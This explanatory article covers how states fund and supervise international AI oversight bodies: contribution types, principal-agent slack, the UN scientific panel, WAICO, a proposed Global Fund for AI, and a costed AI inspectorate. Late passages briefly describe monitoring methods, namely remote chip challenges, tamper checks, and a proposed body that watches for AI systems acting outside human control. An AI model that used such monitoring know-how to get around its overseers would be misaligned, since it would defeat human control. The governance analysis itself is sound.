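# How member states fund and supervise international AI oversight bodies

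## What does it mean for states to fund and supervise an AI oversight body?

An international AI oversight body is an organization that several states set up to assess, set standards for or inspect the development of artificial intelligence. Some already exist, and researchers, officials and company leaders have proposed stronger ones with the power to inspect. Such a body cannot levy taxes, so its member states supply most of its money. They also appoint its leaders, whom no electorate chooses, and have the authority to change its instructions. The body cannot do its work if member states pay too little, and nobody else has the standing to correct it if they fail to supervise it.

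### Inspecting and supervising

Writers on international organizations use "monitoring" in two senses. *Delegation Success and Policy Failure* (Tierney, 2008), a study of the United Nations weapons inspections in Iraq, uses it for the inspectors' scrutiny of Iraq. *Delegation under anarchy*, a 2006 book chapter by Hawkins, Lake and colleagues, including Tierney, uses it for what states do to control an international organization. The double meaning is confusing for an AI oversight body, which both monitors others and is monitored itself. It is clearer to say that the body inspects AI developers, for instance by visiting a data centre, and that the member states supervise the body, for instance by reading its accounts and asking its director whether the visits took place and were done well.

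One treaty can authorize a body to oversee states and also put that body under their supervision. The Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) authorizes the Agency to check that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, and calls these checks "safeguards". It also puts the Agency's Director General under the authority and control of a Board of Governors, on which member states sit. The Statute forbids the Director General and the staff to take instructions from anyone outside the Agency, and members promise not to try to influence them. A government that dislikes an inspection can therefore complain at the Board, but it has no right to instruct the inspector.

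The IAEA Statute reserves some Board seats for the members most advanced in nuclear technology, so states with a great deal to inspect help supervise the agency. An AI oversight body set up the same way would give the leading AI states a say over the inspectors of their own companies.

### Where the money comes from

An *assessed contribution* is a payment that each member must make, set by an agreed formula. The *scale of assessments* is the table that sets each member's percentage. The United Nations bases its 2025–2027 scale on national income, averaged over three- and six-year periods and adjusted for debt and low income per head, according to the UN's *Committee on Contributions*. Curl (2024) notes in *A Financial Primer on a New International AI Organization* that the International Maritime Organization instead charges its members by the tonnage of their merchant fleets.

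A *voluntary contribution* is a payment that a state or other donor may make, change or stop at will. Over 75 percent of the World Health Organization's annual budget came from such payments when Curl wrote. The United Nations calls voluntary contributions that come without conditions "core" funding.

An *earmarked contribution* is a voluntary contribution that the donor restricts to a purpose, project or place. For example, IAEA member states run programmes to support its safeguards work, 23 of them in 2023, and when these programmes give money they usually earmark it for a specific activity, such as research on inspection technology. The Agency must pay for the inspections themselves from its regular budget, which assessed contributions finance (Mayhew and Kirsten 2023, *Navigating the IAEA Budget Process*). In United Nations development and humanitarian assistance, earmarking has become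 the norm, accounting for roughly 81 percent of the total by 2023, according to the Global Governance Forum's *Earmarked Funding at the United Nations*.

*Host-state funding* comes from the country where the body has its headquarters. The host government might lend a new AI body an office building rent-free and pay its first twenty staff. This is a convenient way to start because the host can act before the member states have agreed on how much each will contribute, but it leaves the body dependent on one government.

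*Fees* are charges for a service. The International Organization for Standardization drew nearly a third of its 2023 revenue from royalties on sales of the technical standards it publishes. Curl suggests that a body enforcing AI standards could similarly charge companies for audits.

These categories overlap in practice. The UN Chief Executives Board's *Budgetary and financial situation of the organizations of the United Nations system* (2024) sorts all revenue into assessed, voluntary core, voluntary earmarked and "other", with no separate heading for host states.

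### One budget year

Imagine a body with 20 members that inspects large AI data centres and spends $100 million a year. That sum lies within the $50 million to $500 million that Curl estimates for an organization enforcing AI standards. Its members have agreed on this scale, and they pay for everything through assessed contributions:

| Number of members | Share of each | Yearly payment of each |
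|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | $25 million |
| 3 | 10% | $10 million |
| 6 | 5% | $5 million |
| 10 | 1.5% | $1.5 million |

Work on the budget starts the year before. The secretariat, the body's permanent staff, drafts a plan for forty inspections and estimates its cost. At the IAEA, the Director General prepares the equivalent estimates under the agency's *Financial Regulations*, and the Board submits them to the General Conference, the yearly meeting of all members.

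Members bargain a good deal between those two steps. Mayhew and Kirsten describe a draft that reaches members in the first quarter of the year, a working group with one chair from a developed country and one from a developing country, a committee meeting in early May and a Board meeting in June. Members usually disagree over how to balance programmes that promote nuclear technology with programmes for safeguards, safety and security. The Board needs a two-thirds majority to settle the amount. The General Conference can then approve the budget or send it back with recommendations.

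Suppose the imagined secretariat asks for $110 million and the governing board approves $100 million. The body is then $10 million short of what it says it needs before any member misses a payment. This happens to real inspectorates. For 2023, the IAEA's Director General asked for an 11.6 percent budget increase just to keep pace with inflation, and the members approved 6.6 percent.

The imagined body sends its invoices in January and gives members 30 days to pay, a rule copied from the IAEA. Seventeen members pay on time. The largest does not, because its parliament has yet to pass a national budget, and two of the members with 5 percent shares also miss the deadline without giving a reason. Together the three owe $35 million.

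The body has $10 million in a *working capital fund*, a cash reserve that many governing bodies require for cash shortfalls. With the $65 million that has arrived, it has $75 million. It spends about $8.3 million a month, so the cash will run out at the end of September. The director foresees this, and in spring she freezes hiring and cuts the programme from forty inspections to thirty. The three members pay in December, when it is too late to organize more inspections, so the accounts for the year show money left over.

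Late payment on this scale is plausible. Onmanorama (2026), an Indian news outlet, reported from the Secretary-General's figures that the United Nations ended 2025 with a record $1.6 billion in unpaid assessments, and that its arrears (contributions due and unpaid) across the regular budget, peacekeeping and two tribunals exceed $6.5 billion. At the end of 2021, members owed the IAEA's regular budget €81 million, about a fifth of that year's budget.

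Penalties for late payment take effect slowly. The IAEA counts a contribution as one year in arrears if it is still unpaid on 1 January of the following year, and a member more than two years behind can lose its vote. The three late payers in the example disrupted a quarter of the inspection programme, but they would have paid before that 1 January and so faced no penalty.

After the year ends, an external auditor, an accountant independent of the secretariat, examines the accounts and reports to the members. According to the UN's *Administrative and Budgetary Committee (Fifth Committee)*, an advisory committee examines both the Secretary-General's proposed budget and the auditors' reports for the General Assembly, so the same people see the plan and the outcome. In the imagined body, the auditor finds the accounts in order but notes that the staff carried out thirty inspections instead of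 forty, and that several of them lasted one day instead of the planned five.

The board's members decide how to respond to the auditor's report. *When Do International Organizations Engage in Agency Slack?* (Heldt, Mello and colleagues, 2022) compares sixteen United Nations institutions and looks for four signs that member states have reacted to unwanted conduct: they bring in an outside evaluator, set up a committee to watch the organization, cut its budget or cut its staff. The board could do any of these. It could also summon the director and ask about the one-day visits, which would be easier. If it discusses the report only briefly and takes no action, the short inspections will probably continue.

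### Public goods, agents and slack

Economists call something a *public good* when it benefits all members whether or not they paid for it. If inspections make a catastrophic AI accident less likely, they protect both the member that paid $25 million and the member that paid nothing. *Free riding* is enjoying such a good while leaving others to pay for it. An oversight body cannot easily exclude a non-payer from the lower risk of an accident, but it can refuse access to scientific reports or model evaluations, and Curl lists both among the possible penalties.

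Political scientists use two terms from economics to describe the relationship between states and their organizations. The member states are the *principal*, which delegates a task, and the oversight body is the *agent*, which carries it out. Hawkins and colleagues define delegation as a conditional grant of authority that the principal can revoke.

The member states are a *collective principal*, meaning they must agree before they can instruct their common agent. Tierney's main example is UNSCOM, the commission that the UN Security Council created in 1991 to verify the elimination of Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. No single state could direct it, hire its staff or dismiss its head. When Russia and France complained in 1998 that the inspectors were too aggressive, the inspectors carried on. A new order needed nine of the Council's fifteen votes and no veto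 from the five permanent members, who disagreed with each other. The United States had met the same obstacle earlier, when UNSCOM set up its own intelligence-analysis unit over American objections.

*Slack* is the gap between what the agent does and what its principals asked for. Hawkins and colleagues distinguish *shirking*, where the agent makes less effort than it should, from *slippage*, where it shifts policy towards its own preferences. The one-day visits in the example were shirking if they came from idleness. It would be slippage if inspectors neglected dangerous capabilities because they found copyright more interesting. An inspector who chooses which site to visit without asking the members is using freedom of action they gave her, which is different from slack and necessary for surprise visits.

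It can be hard to tell from outside how much autonomy an agent has. Hawkins and colleagues wrote that the inspectors in Iraq had little, because the United States and other Security Council members constantly pressed them for particular results. Two years later Tierney, who co-wrote that chapter, concluded that the United States could do very little to shape the inspectors' behaviour. His later judgement is more convincing on the question of who could give the inspectors orders, because it rests on a series of documented episodes, while the earlier remark is a one-sentence illustration. A powerful member can put real pressure on an agent, but this is different from the members supervising it collectively.

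### Two problems and how they interact

States can fail an oversight body in two ways. *Under-contribution* means giving the body less than its assigned task requires, by approving too small a budget, paying late or not paying. *Under-supervision* means checking its work less than is worthwhile for the member states as a group.

A state that pays little has little financial reason to supervise. Suppose one of the 1.5 percent members in the example hires an analyst for $150,000 a year to review the body's spending, and she finds $2 million of waste. If the body returns the saving to its members in proportion to their shares, her government gets back $30,000. The largest member, which did nothing, gets $500,000. Supervision is therefore also a public good, and small contributors can free ride on it as late payers free ride on the inspections. States can have other motives to supervise. A small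 state with one important AI company may watch the inspectors very closely, though more to protect the company than to improve the inspections.

States that come to distrust a body they supervise may also cut its funding. Heldt and colleagues recount that in 1993 the UN's Joint Inspection Unit, which reviews UN organizations, found the World Health Organization deficient in improving local health systems. Member states froze the regular budget and major donors cut their funding. The United States stopped paying its contribution to UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, after UNESCO admitted Palestine as a full member in 2011.

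In the WHO case, an outside review had found a failure of performance. The UNESCO case was different. According to Heldt and colleagues, the American government thought the secretariat had pushed policy towards its own preferences, but the member states had admitted Palestine by a vote in UNESCO's General Conference, the meeting of all its members. An agent that follows a decision of its collective principal is not slacking, even if one member objects. By withholding its money, the United States imposed alone a penalty that it would have needed other members' votes to impose through the organization. Heldt and colleagues also warn that budget cuts can have causes unrelated to an organization's conduct, so a falling budget is weak evidence that members have been supervising.

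Funding gaps also make supervision harder. When the board of the imagined body asks why ten inspections did not happen, the director can truthfully answer that three members paid eleven months late. She can give the same reason for the one-day visits, and the board will have trouble checking whether that is also true.

A state that distrusts the oversight body can also keep giving but earmark its contributions. The UN Chief Executives Board notes that each earmarked contribution generally carries its own reporting requirement, so the donor can follow its own project without relying on the oversight body's board. Graham (2015) argues in *Money and multilateralism* that earmarking moves funding decisions from the members collectively to individual donors. Earmarking may well relieve under-contribution, but a government that receives a detailed report on the project it paid for has less reason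 to examine the whole organization's accounts, which cover the inspections.

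## How are today's international AI bodies paid for and supervised?

The international AI bodies that existed in late 2026 study AI or help governments cooperate on it. The two newest are a scientific panel the United Nations created in 2025 and an organization China launched in Shanghai in 2026. The panel has no assessed contributions of its own and relies on UN staff and donations. The Shanghai organization has a founding treaty, but officials have publicly discussed its aims more than who will pay for it.

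### The UN scientific panel and the Global Dialogue

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI consists of 40 experts who review existing research on AI's capabilities, risks and effects and publish one summary report a year. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting where governments, companies, researchers and others discuss that report. The UN General Assembly, in which every member state has one vote, created both in August 2025 through resolution 79/325 (published in Russian as *Круг ведения и условия создания и функционирования Независимой международной научной группы*, 2025) and limited them to non-military uses of AI.

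The Assembly did not set a budget or a scale of assessments for the panel. It asked the Secretary-General to arrange secretariat support within existing resources, using staff from across the UN system. It also encouraged states, companies, financial institutions, foundations and other donors to contribute voluntarily, for example to cover travel for participants from developing countries. The UN must publish information about these contributions.

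Because the UN supports the panel from existing resources, officials who prepare its documents have less time for other UN programmes. Assessed contributions probably pay for part of this support, but the UN agencies that lend staff have their own budgets and governing boards, so a government would have to collect figures from several places to work out the panel's full cost. The panel also depends on the UN, which ended 2025 with record unpaid assessments.

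The Dialogue is easier to run cheaply because it lasts one or two days a year, alternates between Geneva and New York, and takes place alongside existing UN conferences. The panel's work takes much more time. In June 2026 its co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, briefed the Assembly (UN Transcripts, *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing*, 2026, automatic transcript). Bengio said most members attended two or three meetings a week. He credited a retreat in Madrid in April with settling the structure of the first report, and he asked governments to keep funding such meetings. The panel therefore already depends on voluntary funding for meetings its co-chair considers vital.

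Some of that money could come from AI companies. The Assembly invited private donors to contribute and set no limit on the size of their gifts, so a developer could help pay for a panel that assesses the risks of its products. Publication would let outsiders notice such a gift but would not prevent it. The resolution's conflict-of-interest rules apply to the panel's members, not its donors.

#### How the Assembly supervises the panel

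The Assembly has most control when it appoints the members. The Secretary-General holds an open competition and proposes 40 people, no more than two of whom may share a nationality or affiliation. UN system employees may not serve. In February 2026 the Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. The members come from universities, companies, civil society, governments and international organizations, and their term runs until 11 February 2029, according to Minkara (2026).

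The United States has a veto in the Security Council but not in the Assembly, so it could not block the appointments. However, a majority of the Assembly cannot make the United States, or any other country that loses a vote, donate to the panel.

Once the members are appointed, the Assembly has fewer ways to intervene. The resolution contains no procedure for dismissing a member before the three-year term ends, and it gives the panel no budget of its own for governments to debate each year. It also adds no separate audit to the ordinary examination of the UN's accounts. The co-chairs brief the Assembly once or twice a year. At its session beginning in September 2027, the Assembly will review the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement that led to the panel, and can consider widening the panel's terms of reference.

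At the June briefing, each group of states had five minutes to speak and each individual state had three, after which the microphone switched off. Most speakers asked about AI itself, especially the gap between rich and poor countries. Several also tried to steer the panel:

- The European Union asked how the panel manages conflicts of interest, since many members have ties to technology companies, AI laboratories or national research institutes. It also wanted safeguards to keep those organizations out of the panel's internal deliberations.
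- India called for strict adherence to the mandate and equal attention to the ways developing countries can benefit from AI.
- Russia wanted a politically neutral report that dealt only with non-military matters.
- France urged the panel to protect its independence and not to be afraid of sounding the alarm.

These requests are hard to satisfy together. A panel that follows France's advice might seem to India to be neglecting the benefits of AI. None of the speakers can instruct the panel alone, so the co-chairs have considerable freedom in how they respond.

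Asked about the panel's independence, Ressa listed its safeguards. Members update their disclosures of interests throughout their term, the people who support the panel have limited roles, and strict rules govern who can attend meetings or see documents. Bengio added that the panel does not make policy recommendations because doing so would quickly politicize it. He said each member can review the finished text and refuse to endorse it, though nobody objected to the first report. The report records any objections, but no single member can block publication.

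The safeguards against interference also limit what governments can check. Governments cannot sit in on the deliberations, and Ressa did not name anyone outside the panel who verifies the disclosures. The Assembly made disclosure compulsory but did not specify who may read the declarations. Scientific independence probably justifies these limits, since a government with access to drafts could press its own nationals to change them. Governments can still judge the panel by its report, which summarizes existing research, so other scientists can compare it with the underlying studies. An inspector's findings about a private data centre would be much harder for outsiders to check.

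The panel's first report shows why member states should consider their own conduct before blaming a body for falling short. The Assembly had asked for an annual report, but the panel released a preliminary one on 1 July 2026 and promised its first comprehensive report for 2027 (United Nations, 2026). The members had less than five months to write because the Assembly had taken almost six months to appoint them after creating the panel. Ressa also warned that agreement among 40 people pushes a text towards the centre, and called the result "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". A cautious report may therefore reflect the procedure rather than a lack of effort.

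### The World AI Cooperation Organization

Twenty-nine countries signed an agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026 to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). The agreement describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organization, based in Shanghai, that promotes international cooperation and global governance on AI, according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The first signatories included Russia, Brazil, Serbia, Cuba, 10 African countries and 12 Asian countries, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). Five more countries, including Iran and Vietnam, signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

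By November China counted 38 founding members, but they had not necessarily all agreed to pay. A state that signs a treaty usually has to ratify or formally accept it before its obligations apply, and countries were still doing so in late 2026. China's legislature approved the agreement on 6 November (北京日报, *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定*, 2026). Three days later a foreign ministry spokesman said that China was the first to ratify and that it would push to get the organization working, with a focus on practical cooperation and training for developing countries (第一财经 [Yicai], *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺*, 2026).

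Russia's government followed, accepting the agreement by 18 November and telling its foreign ministry to notify China, according to Вести.ru's *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ*. *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ*, on the Russian business site Klerk (Клерк.ру), gives 26 November as the date the agreement takes effect. But it gives the same date for the Russian decree, so the date may mark only Russia's acceptance, not the organization's legal start.

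Russia's digital ministry gave the fullest official description of the agreement's contents to the newspaper Kommersant for its article *Нейросетям подписали глобальное развитие*. The ministry called it a framework agreement under which members will coordinate their efforts, share expertise, run joint research and pilot projects, and work out common approaches to assessing how effective and safe AI systems are. Cooperation is voluntary and subject to each country's laws. The agreement does not oblige members to use particular AI models, and it does not regulate technology transfers.

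Клерк.ру reports that Russia's foreign ministry has published the agreement. But in these public accounts neither government explains how much members will pay, how they will vote on a budget or who will audit the spending. China proposed the organization, hosts it and is its depositary, the government that keeps the treaty and receives notice when other states join. These roles give China a large part in starting the organization, but they do not show that it will pay the running costs or control the budget.

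If China does pay for nearly everything, the other members will have little financial reason to supervise the organization. The Russian ministry also said that joint projects would be based on separate agreements. If those projects have their own funding, part of the spending may be outside the members' collective control, as earmarked contributions are elsewhere.

### Work that national governments and the OECD pay for

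Some international work on AI has no budget of its own. The International AI Safety Report, a review of research that Bengio also chairs, has its secretariat in the British government's AI Security Institute, so Britain carries much of the burden. National AI safety institutes cooperate in an international network, but each government funds and supervises its own institute as a domestic agency. Governments therefore don't have to negotiate how much each contributes, but they have no vote on whether a foreign institute they rely on keeps its budget.

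A group of governments founded the Global Partnership on AI in 2020 to support research and cooperation on AI. In 2024 they merged it with the AI work of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries. The merger gave the partnership an established secretariat and financial controls, but it also left some members with less say over money than others. India, for example, belongs to the partnership but not to the OECD, whose Council approves the OECD budget.

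### The proposed fund for AI capacity

The UN Secretary-General's July 2025 report, *人工智能能力建设的创新自愿筹资备选方案* (A/79/966, Chinese version), sets out ways to pay for AI capacity in poorer countries. Its main proposal is a Global Fund for AI, which an expert advisory body had recommended the year before. The fund would help countries acquire a minimum of computing power, data, AI models and skilled people, but it would not oversee AI developers.

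The fund could nevertheless affect how well states supervise an oversight body. In 2024, 59 percent of UN member states and 84 percent of the least developed countries had no national AI strategy. A government without AI specialists will struggle to judge whether an international body has assessed a model competently. The Secretary-General argues that a minimum level of capacity would let such countries participate meaningfully in discussions of AI rules and standards.

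He proposes an initial $1 billion to $3 billion, which could start moving a group of countries out of the lowest of five levels of AI development within two to four years. Governments and philanthropic foundations would voluntarily provide the core funding. If the fund spent everything over that period, it would pay out $250 million to $1.5 billion a year. Even $250 million is in the middle of the range Curl estimates for an organization enforcing AI standards.

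#### How the fund would raise money

The Secretary-General's most unusual suggestion is that large technology platforms donate 0.01 to 0.05 percent of the value of certain transactions. He expects that customers and shareholders would hardly notice. Raising $1 billion would require $10 trillion of transactions at the lower rate or $2 trillion at the higher rate, so the scheme would work only if a group of very large companies joined.

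The Secretary-General compares the AI scheme to an airline ticket levy that has raised more than $2.5 billion for global health since 2006. That is roughly $130 million a year, far less than the AI fund would need at the start. The comparison is also imperfect because governments impose the ticket levy, while a platform could leave the AI scheme at any time. He acknowledges that his version is a donation, not a tax. He suggests similar voluntary payments from exchanges that trade digital assets.

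A second method is to borrow against donors' promises. The model is a scheme that finances vaccines:

1. Donor governments make legally binding pledges to pay over 10 to 20 years.
2. The World Bank, acting as treasury manager, issues bonds backed by those pledges.
3. Investors buy the bonds, and the proceeds go to vaccination programmes immediately.
4. The donors' later payments repay the investors.

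In their first five years, bonds backed by donors' pledges nearly doubled the money available to Gavi, the alliance that runs the vaccination programmes. The pledges still have to cover the repayments, so the bonds do not make donors more generous. Pledging remains voluntary, but a donor cannot freely abandon a legally binding pledge once it is made, which removes one of the main weaknesses of voluntary contributions.

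Creditors could also cancel part of a poor country's debt if it invested an equal amount in AI infrastructure, skills and institutions. The fund would receive no cash. The creditor would give up the repayments, and someone would have to check that the debtor had invested as promised.

Instead of giving money, companies could provide services such as computing credits or training, at cost or below the market price. In return they would gain access to new markets and skilled workers. These contributions are difficult to supervise because the donor knows far more than the recipient about what they are worth. A company might count spare computing capacity as a large donation, and a country could become dependent on the company's products.

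In early 2025 an African summit committed to a $60 billion AI fund, and the European Union announced €200 billion for AI investment. The Secretary-General observes that many such plans are still preliminary and that some sponsors announced them before identifying the source of the money. Even if the African fund reached all 54 African countries, 48 vulnerable countries elsewhere might receive nothing from the recent initiatives. He also fears that new funds will compete and duplicate each other's administration. To prevent this, he suggests a forum that would hold no money itself, where funders would compare their plans every quarter and agree on common ways to measure results.

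#### Who would supervise the fund

A steering committee of donors, UN bodies and other interested parties, including recipients' representatives, would guide the fund's decisions. Independent technical experts would review each investment. A separate advisory group would let small donors and civil society give their views and would guard against too much commercial influence. The fund would publish its contributions and decisions, and it could have a fixed lifespan, with targets and a plan for closing once it had met them.

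The Secretary-General's proposals for evaluating the fund's results are stronger than those for checking its finances. He recommends independent evaluation while projects are under way, open data and a yearly public report on what the grants achieved. Payments could depend on whether a country reached agreed milestones. But the financial reports would show only the fund's total spending, and he does not say who would audit the fund.

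He holds up the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria as a model and mentions its independent inspector general among its strengths. His list of what an AI version would need includes a balanced board, technical reviewers and clear performance measures, but no inspector general. He may have meant to include one, but donors would be wise to settle this before paying, because evaluators who measure whether a training programme worked may not notice that a contractor overcharged for it.

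By mid-2026 parts of the plan had support, but its financing still looked unsettled. The Secretary-General had invited governments to create centres for AI training and exchange and connect them through a UN network. At the June 2026 briefing, Brazil said it actively supported a global network of such centres. According to UN Transcripts, the Group of 77, which speaks for developing countries at the UN, asked at the same meeting whether the scientific panel had considered how innovative financing could work in a predictable and accessible way. Developing countries evidently did not think governments had answered this. The panel could not settle it either, because it does not recommend policies.

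### Can any of these bodies compel an inspection?

The UN panel has no power to inspect. The Assembly instructed it to summarize existing research, and at the June briefing the European Union described it as a body that will not set rules or enforce standards. The Russian government describes WAICO as voluntary and subject to national law, which leaves little room for compulsory inspections, although members may develop shared methods for testing AI systems. The proposed fund could demand evidence from a country that receives its grants, but the country could refuse and give up the money. The British-hosted report, the network of institutes and the OECD partnership have no international power to enter a developer's premises without permission.

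| Body | Task | Who pays, and how much | Who approves the spending | Who audits or evaluates | Power to compel an inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | Summarize research; host discussion | Existing UN resources and voluntary contributions; the resolution sets no sum | UN bodies that supply staff; donors for their own gifts | Ordinary UN audit; no separate audit in the resolution | No |
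| World AI Cooperation Organization | Promote cooperation, training and common approaches to AI safety assessment | Not stated in the official accounts | Not stated in the official accounts | Not stated in the official accounts | None described; cooperation is voluntary |
| International AI Safety Report and national institutes | Review research; evaluate AI systems | National governments, with Britain hosting the report's secretariat | National authorities | National authorities | No international power |
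| Global Partnership on AI, within the OECD | Support research and policy cooperation | Participating governments, through the OECD | OECD Council for the OECD budget | OECD's own audit arrangements | No |
| Global Fund for AI (proposed) | Build AI capacity in poorer countries | Voluntary donors; $1–3 billion at the start | Steering committee that includes donors and recipients | Independent evaluators; no auditor named | No |

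## What would an AI inspection body cost, and who would pay?

A body that inspects AI developers would probably cost between $60 million and $600 million a year, depending mainly on how many developers it covers and whether its own staff test the models. Researchers who have proposed such bodies have written far more about the bodies' powers than about who would fund or supervise them.

### Estimates from other organizations' budgets

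Curl grouped the yearly budgets of 20 international organizations by function and used each group to estimate what a similar AI organization would cost. His estimates were $5–50 million for building scientific consensus, $50–500 million each for coordinating policy and enforcing standards, and $100 million to $1 billion for managing systemic risks and crises. The highest were for joint research and sharing the benefits of AI, at $1–10 billion each. His examples range from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which summarizes climate research on $10 million a year, to the International Space Station, on which member states spend $3 billion a year.

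The method is realistic in that it starts from sums governments have agreed to pay. But members settle a budget by bargaining, and the amount they agree on may be less than the task needs. For 2023, IAEA members approved little more than half of the increase their Director General had requested. A cost estimate for an AI inspectorate based on that budget would include the same shortfall. Curl himself calls the budgets "imperfect proxies".

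Budgets also leave out unpaid work. The IPCC relies on volunteers, and 234 scientists wrote one of its recent assessments, according to *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023). If each of them gave a quarter of their working time and earned $150,000 a year, their labour would be worth about $8.8 million a year, nearly as much as the IPCC's whole budget. The IPCC publishes every five to seven years. Curl expects an AI panel to need a larger budget because it would have to report more often and could not ask as much of volunteers.

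The top of each range is about ten times the bottom, which is too wide for a finance ministry to plan with. Some of the minimums may also be too high. Curl considers it realistic to fund advanced research outside industry and cites an American programme with an estimated budget of $2.6 billion over six years. That is about $430 million a year, less than half his minimum for joint research.

### A costing from the work itself

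The alternative is to list the tasks and price them. Imagine an inspectorate that covers ten developers. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, thinks that international rules for the most advanced AI could concentrate on five to ten of the biggest companies, so ten is the upper end. He also expects each to train such a model only once or twice a year. Suppose, then, that each developer has six large data centres and releases two major models a year. The other assumptions are round numbers in 2026 dollars:

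- Inspectors visit each data centre four times a year. A team of five spends five days on site, and every day on site requires two more for travel, preparation and reporting.
- An inspector works 200 days a year and costs $250,000. Travel costs $5,000 per inspector per visit.
- Fifteen evaluators spend four months testing each model. An evaluator costs $500,000 a year, because AI companies compete for the same people.
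- Each evaluation uses 1,000 advanced chips for 30 days, at a rent of $3 per chip per hour.
- A register of advanced chips and the remote monitoring of data centres cost $20 million a year.
- Management, legal advice, security and offices add 30 percent.

| Item | Calculation | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors | 240 visits × 75 working days ÷ 200 = 90 inspectors | $22.5 million |
| Travel | 240 visits × 5 inspectors × $5,000 | $6.0 million |
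| Evaluators | 20 models × 15 people × 4 months = 100 full-time posts | $50.0 million |
| Computing | 20 models × 720,000 chip-hours × $3 | $43.2 million |
| Chip register and remote monitoring | Assumed | $20.0 million |
| Overheads | 30% of $141.7 million | $42.5 million |
| **Total** | | **$184.2 million** |

The total falls in the lower half of Curl's range for enforcing standards. This is weak confirmation, since the range is so wide and the inputs here are assumptions. It is more informative to change the assumptions one at a time:

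| Change | Total |
|---|---|
| National institutes test the models instead | $63 million |
| Visits last two days instead of five | $167 million |
| Twice as many data centres | $221 million |
| Two inspectors at every data centre day and night, instead of visits | $362 million |
| 45 developers instead of 10, with the same number of data centres | $608 million |

Testing models costs more than three times as much as visiting data centres, so members would save little by shortening the visits and much more by limiting the number of developers covered. The 45 in the last row is Curl's count of companies with the resources to build their own foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other AI products run on. If developers release models more often than twice a year, the cost of testing rises in proportion.

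These sums are small compared with the cost of what the body would inspect. In 2024 Belfield predicted that the computing cluster for a GPT-6-generation model would cost $10–100 billion to build. The inspectorate's $184 million annual budget would be less than 2 percent of even the low estimate. If the largest member paid 25 percent of the budget and the smallest members 1.5 percent each, they would pay $46 million and $2.8 million a year. Britain's national AI safety institute alone had a budget of £100 million, about $132 million, when Curl wrote. Rich countries could afford an international inspectorate, so if they underfund it, the reason is more likely to be political than financial.

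### How the proposals divide the work

The cheapest designs leave most of the checking to national governments. In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) propose an International AI Organization that would certify countries instead of companies. Each government would license its own developers and large data centres. The organization would check whether the country had adopted the international standards and could enforce them. Existing organizations for aviation, shipping and the control of money laundering work similarly.

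Trager and colleagues chose this design partly to protect secrets, because foreign inspectors in a leading laboratory might learn how to copy its models. The design also keeps the international budget small, though much of the expense moves to national regulators. Countries too small or poor to run a regulator could ask the organization to monitor their companies. The more countries do this, the more the organization's costs would resemble those of the imagined inspectorate.

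Belfield's International AI Agency would go further and monitor companies and their computing clusters directly. National AI safety institutes would still test the models, so the $63 million version above is closest to his plan. He would introduce the agency's tasks gradually, starting with those that need few staff, such as comparing what companies publish with what they promised to publish.

Remote checks would come next. An auditor could send a coded challenge to randomly chosen chips, and a chip that failed to respond in time might be busy with an undeclared training run. Visits to data centres would come last, and inspectors might only examine a random sample of chips for signs of tampering with the remote monitoring. The IAEA did not settle on its model inspection agreement until the early 1970s, more than a decade after its founding. An AI agency's first budgets could therefore be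 much smaller than its later ones, and members who join while costs are low may object to the increase.

Ho and colleagues describe four possible institutions. A commission would build scientific consensus, and a governance organization would set standards and perhaps monitor compliance. A "collaborative" would give more countries access to advanced AI, and a joint project would research how to make AI safe. Of these, only the governance organization might carry out inspections. Ho and colleagues leave open how intrusive it should be. Its monitoring could range from collecting countries' own reports to inspecting large data centres, and its cost would depend on where in that range it fell.

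*Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) proposes a body that would work mainly from public information. Its analysts would look for signs that AI systems were acting outside human control, for example in conversations that users post online or in public records of internet infrastructure. Bollinger and colleagues estimate that it would need about $50 million over its first two to three years, or $17–25 million a year. That is roughly a tenth of the imagined inspectorate's budget, but the body would have no right to enter a data centre or demand a company's records. They acknowledge that the most revealing evidence is privately held and that only regulation is likely to make it accessible.

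### Who would supervise the body?

Trager and colleagues give the most detail on supervision. They want a board that represents leading AI states, other states, technical experts and civil society. They suggest that leading AI states could have reserved seats, as leading nuclear states do at the IAEA, and that a country's place on the board could change as its AI industry grows. The governing body could elect staff for limited terms, with regional quotas.

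Elections would let members remove officials who performed badly, but also punish an official who had refused to certify a powerful country. Trager and colleagues warn that states may try to use the organization for political ends or to obtain a rival's technology, and their safeguards are mostly meant to restrain governments that interfere too much. A board whose members attend meetings but don't read the reports would be a different problem, which a balanced membership would not solve.

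Member states would also have to decide how to allocate votes. Trager and colleagues list weighted voting, for instance by the size of a country's economy, as one way to persuade powerful states to join. Curl points out that the European physics laboratory CERN gives every member one vote regardless of how much it pays, and suggests separating votes from contributions in an AI organization so that developing countries have a voice. Linking votes to contributions would give large payers a reason to keep paying, but it could also give the country with the most AI developers the most control over their inspectors. Curl's suggestion therefore seems safer for decisions about individual inspections.

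Belfield's plan for the agency includes no governing board. He does suggest a permanent secretariat for the international AI summits from which the agency might grow. The secretariat would work under whichever government hosts the next summit. Because the host would change each time, it would have difficulty supervising work that lasts several years. Ho and colleagues mainly discuss supervision of the scientific commission, where they want a buffer between the experts and governments. For the governance organization, they say it is unclear which procedures would be both legitimate and effective.

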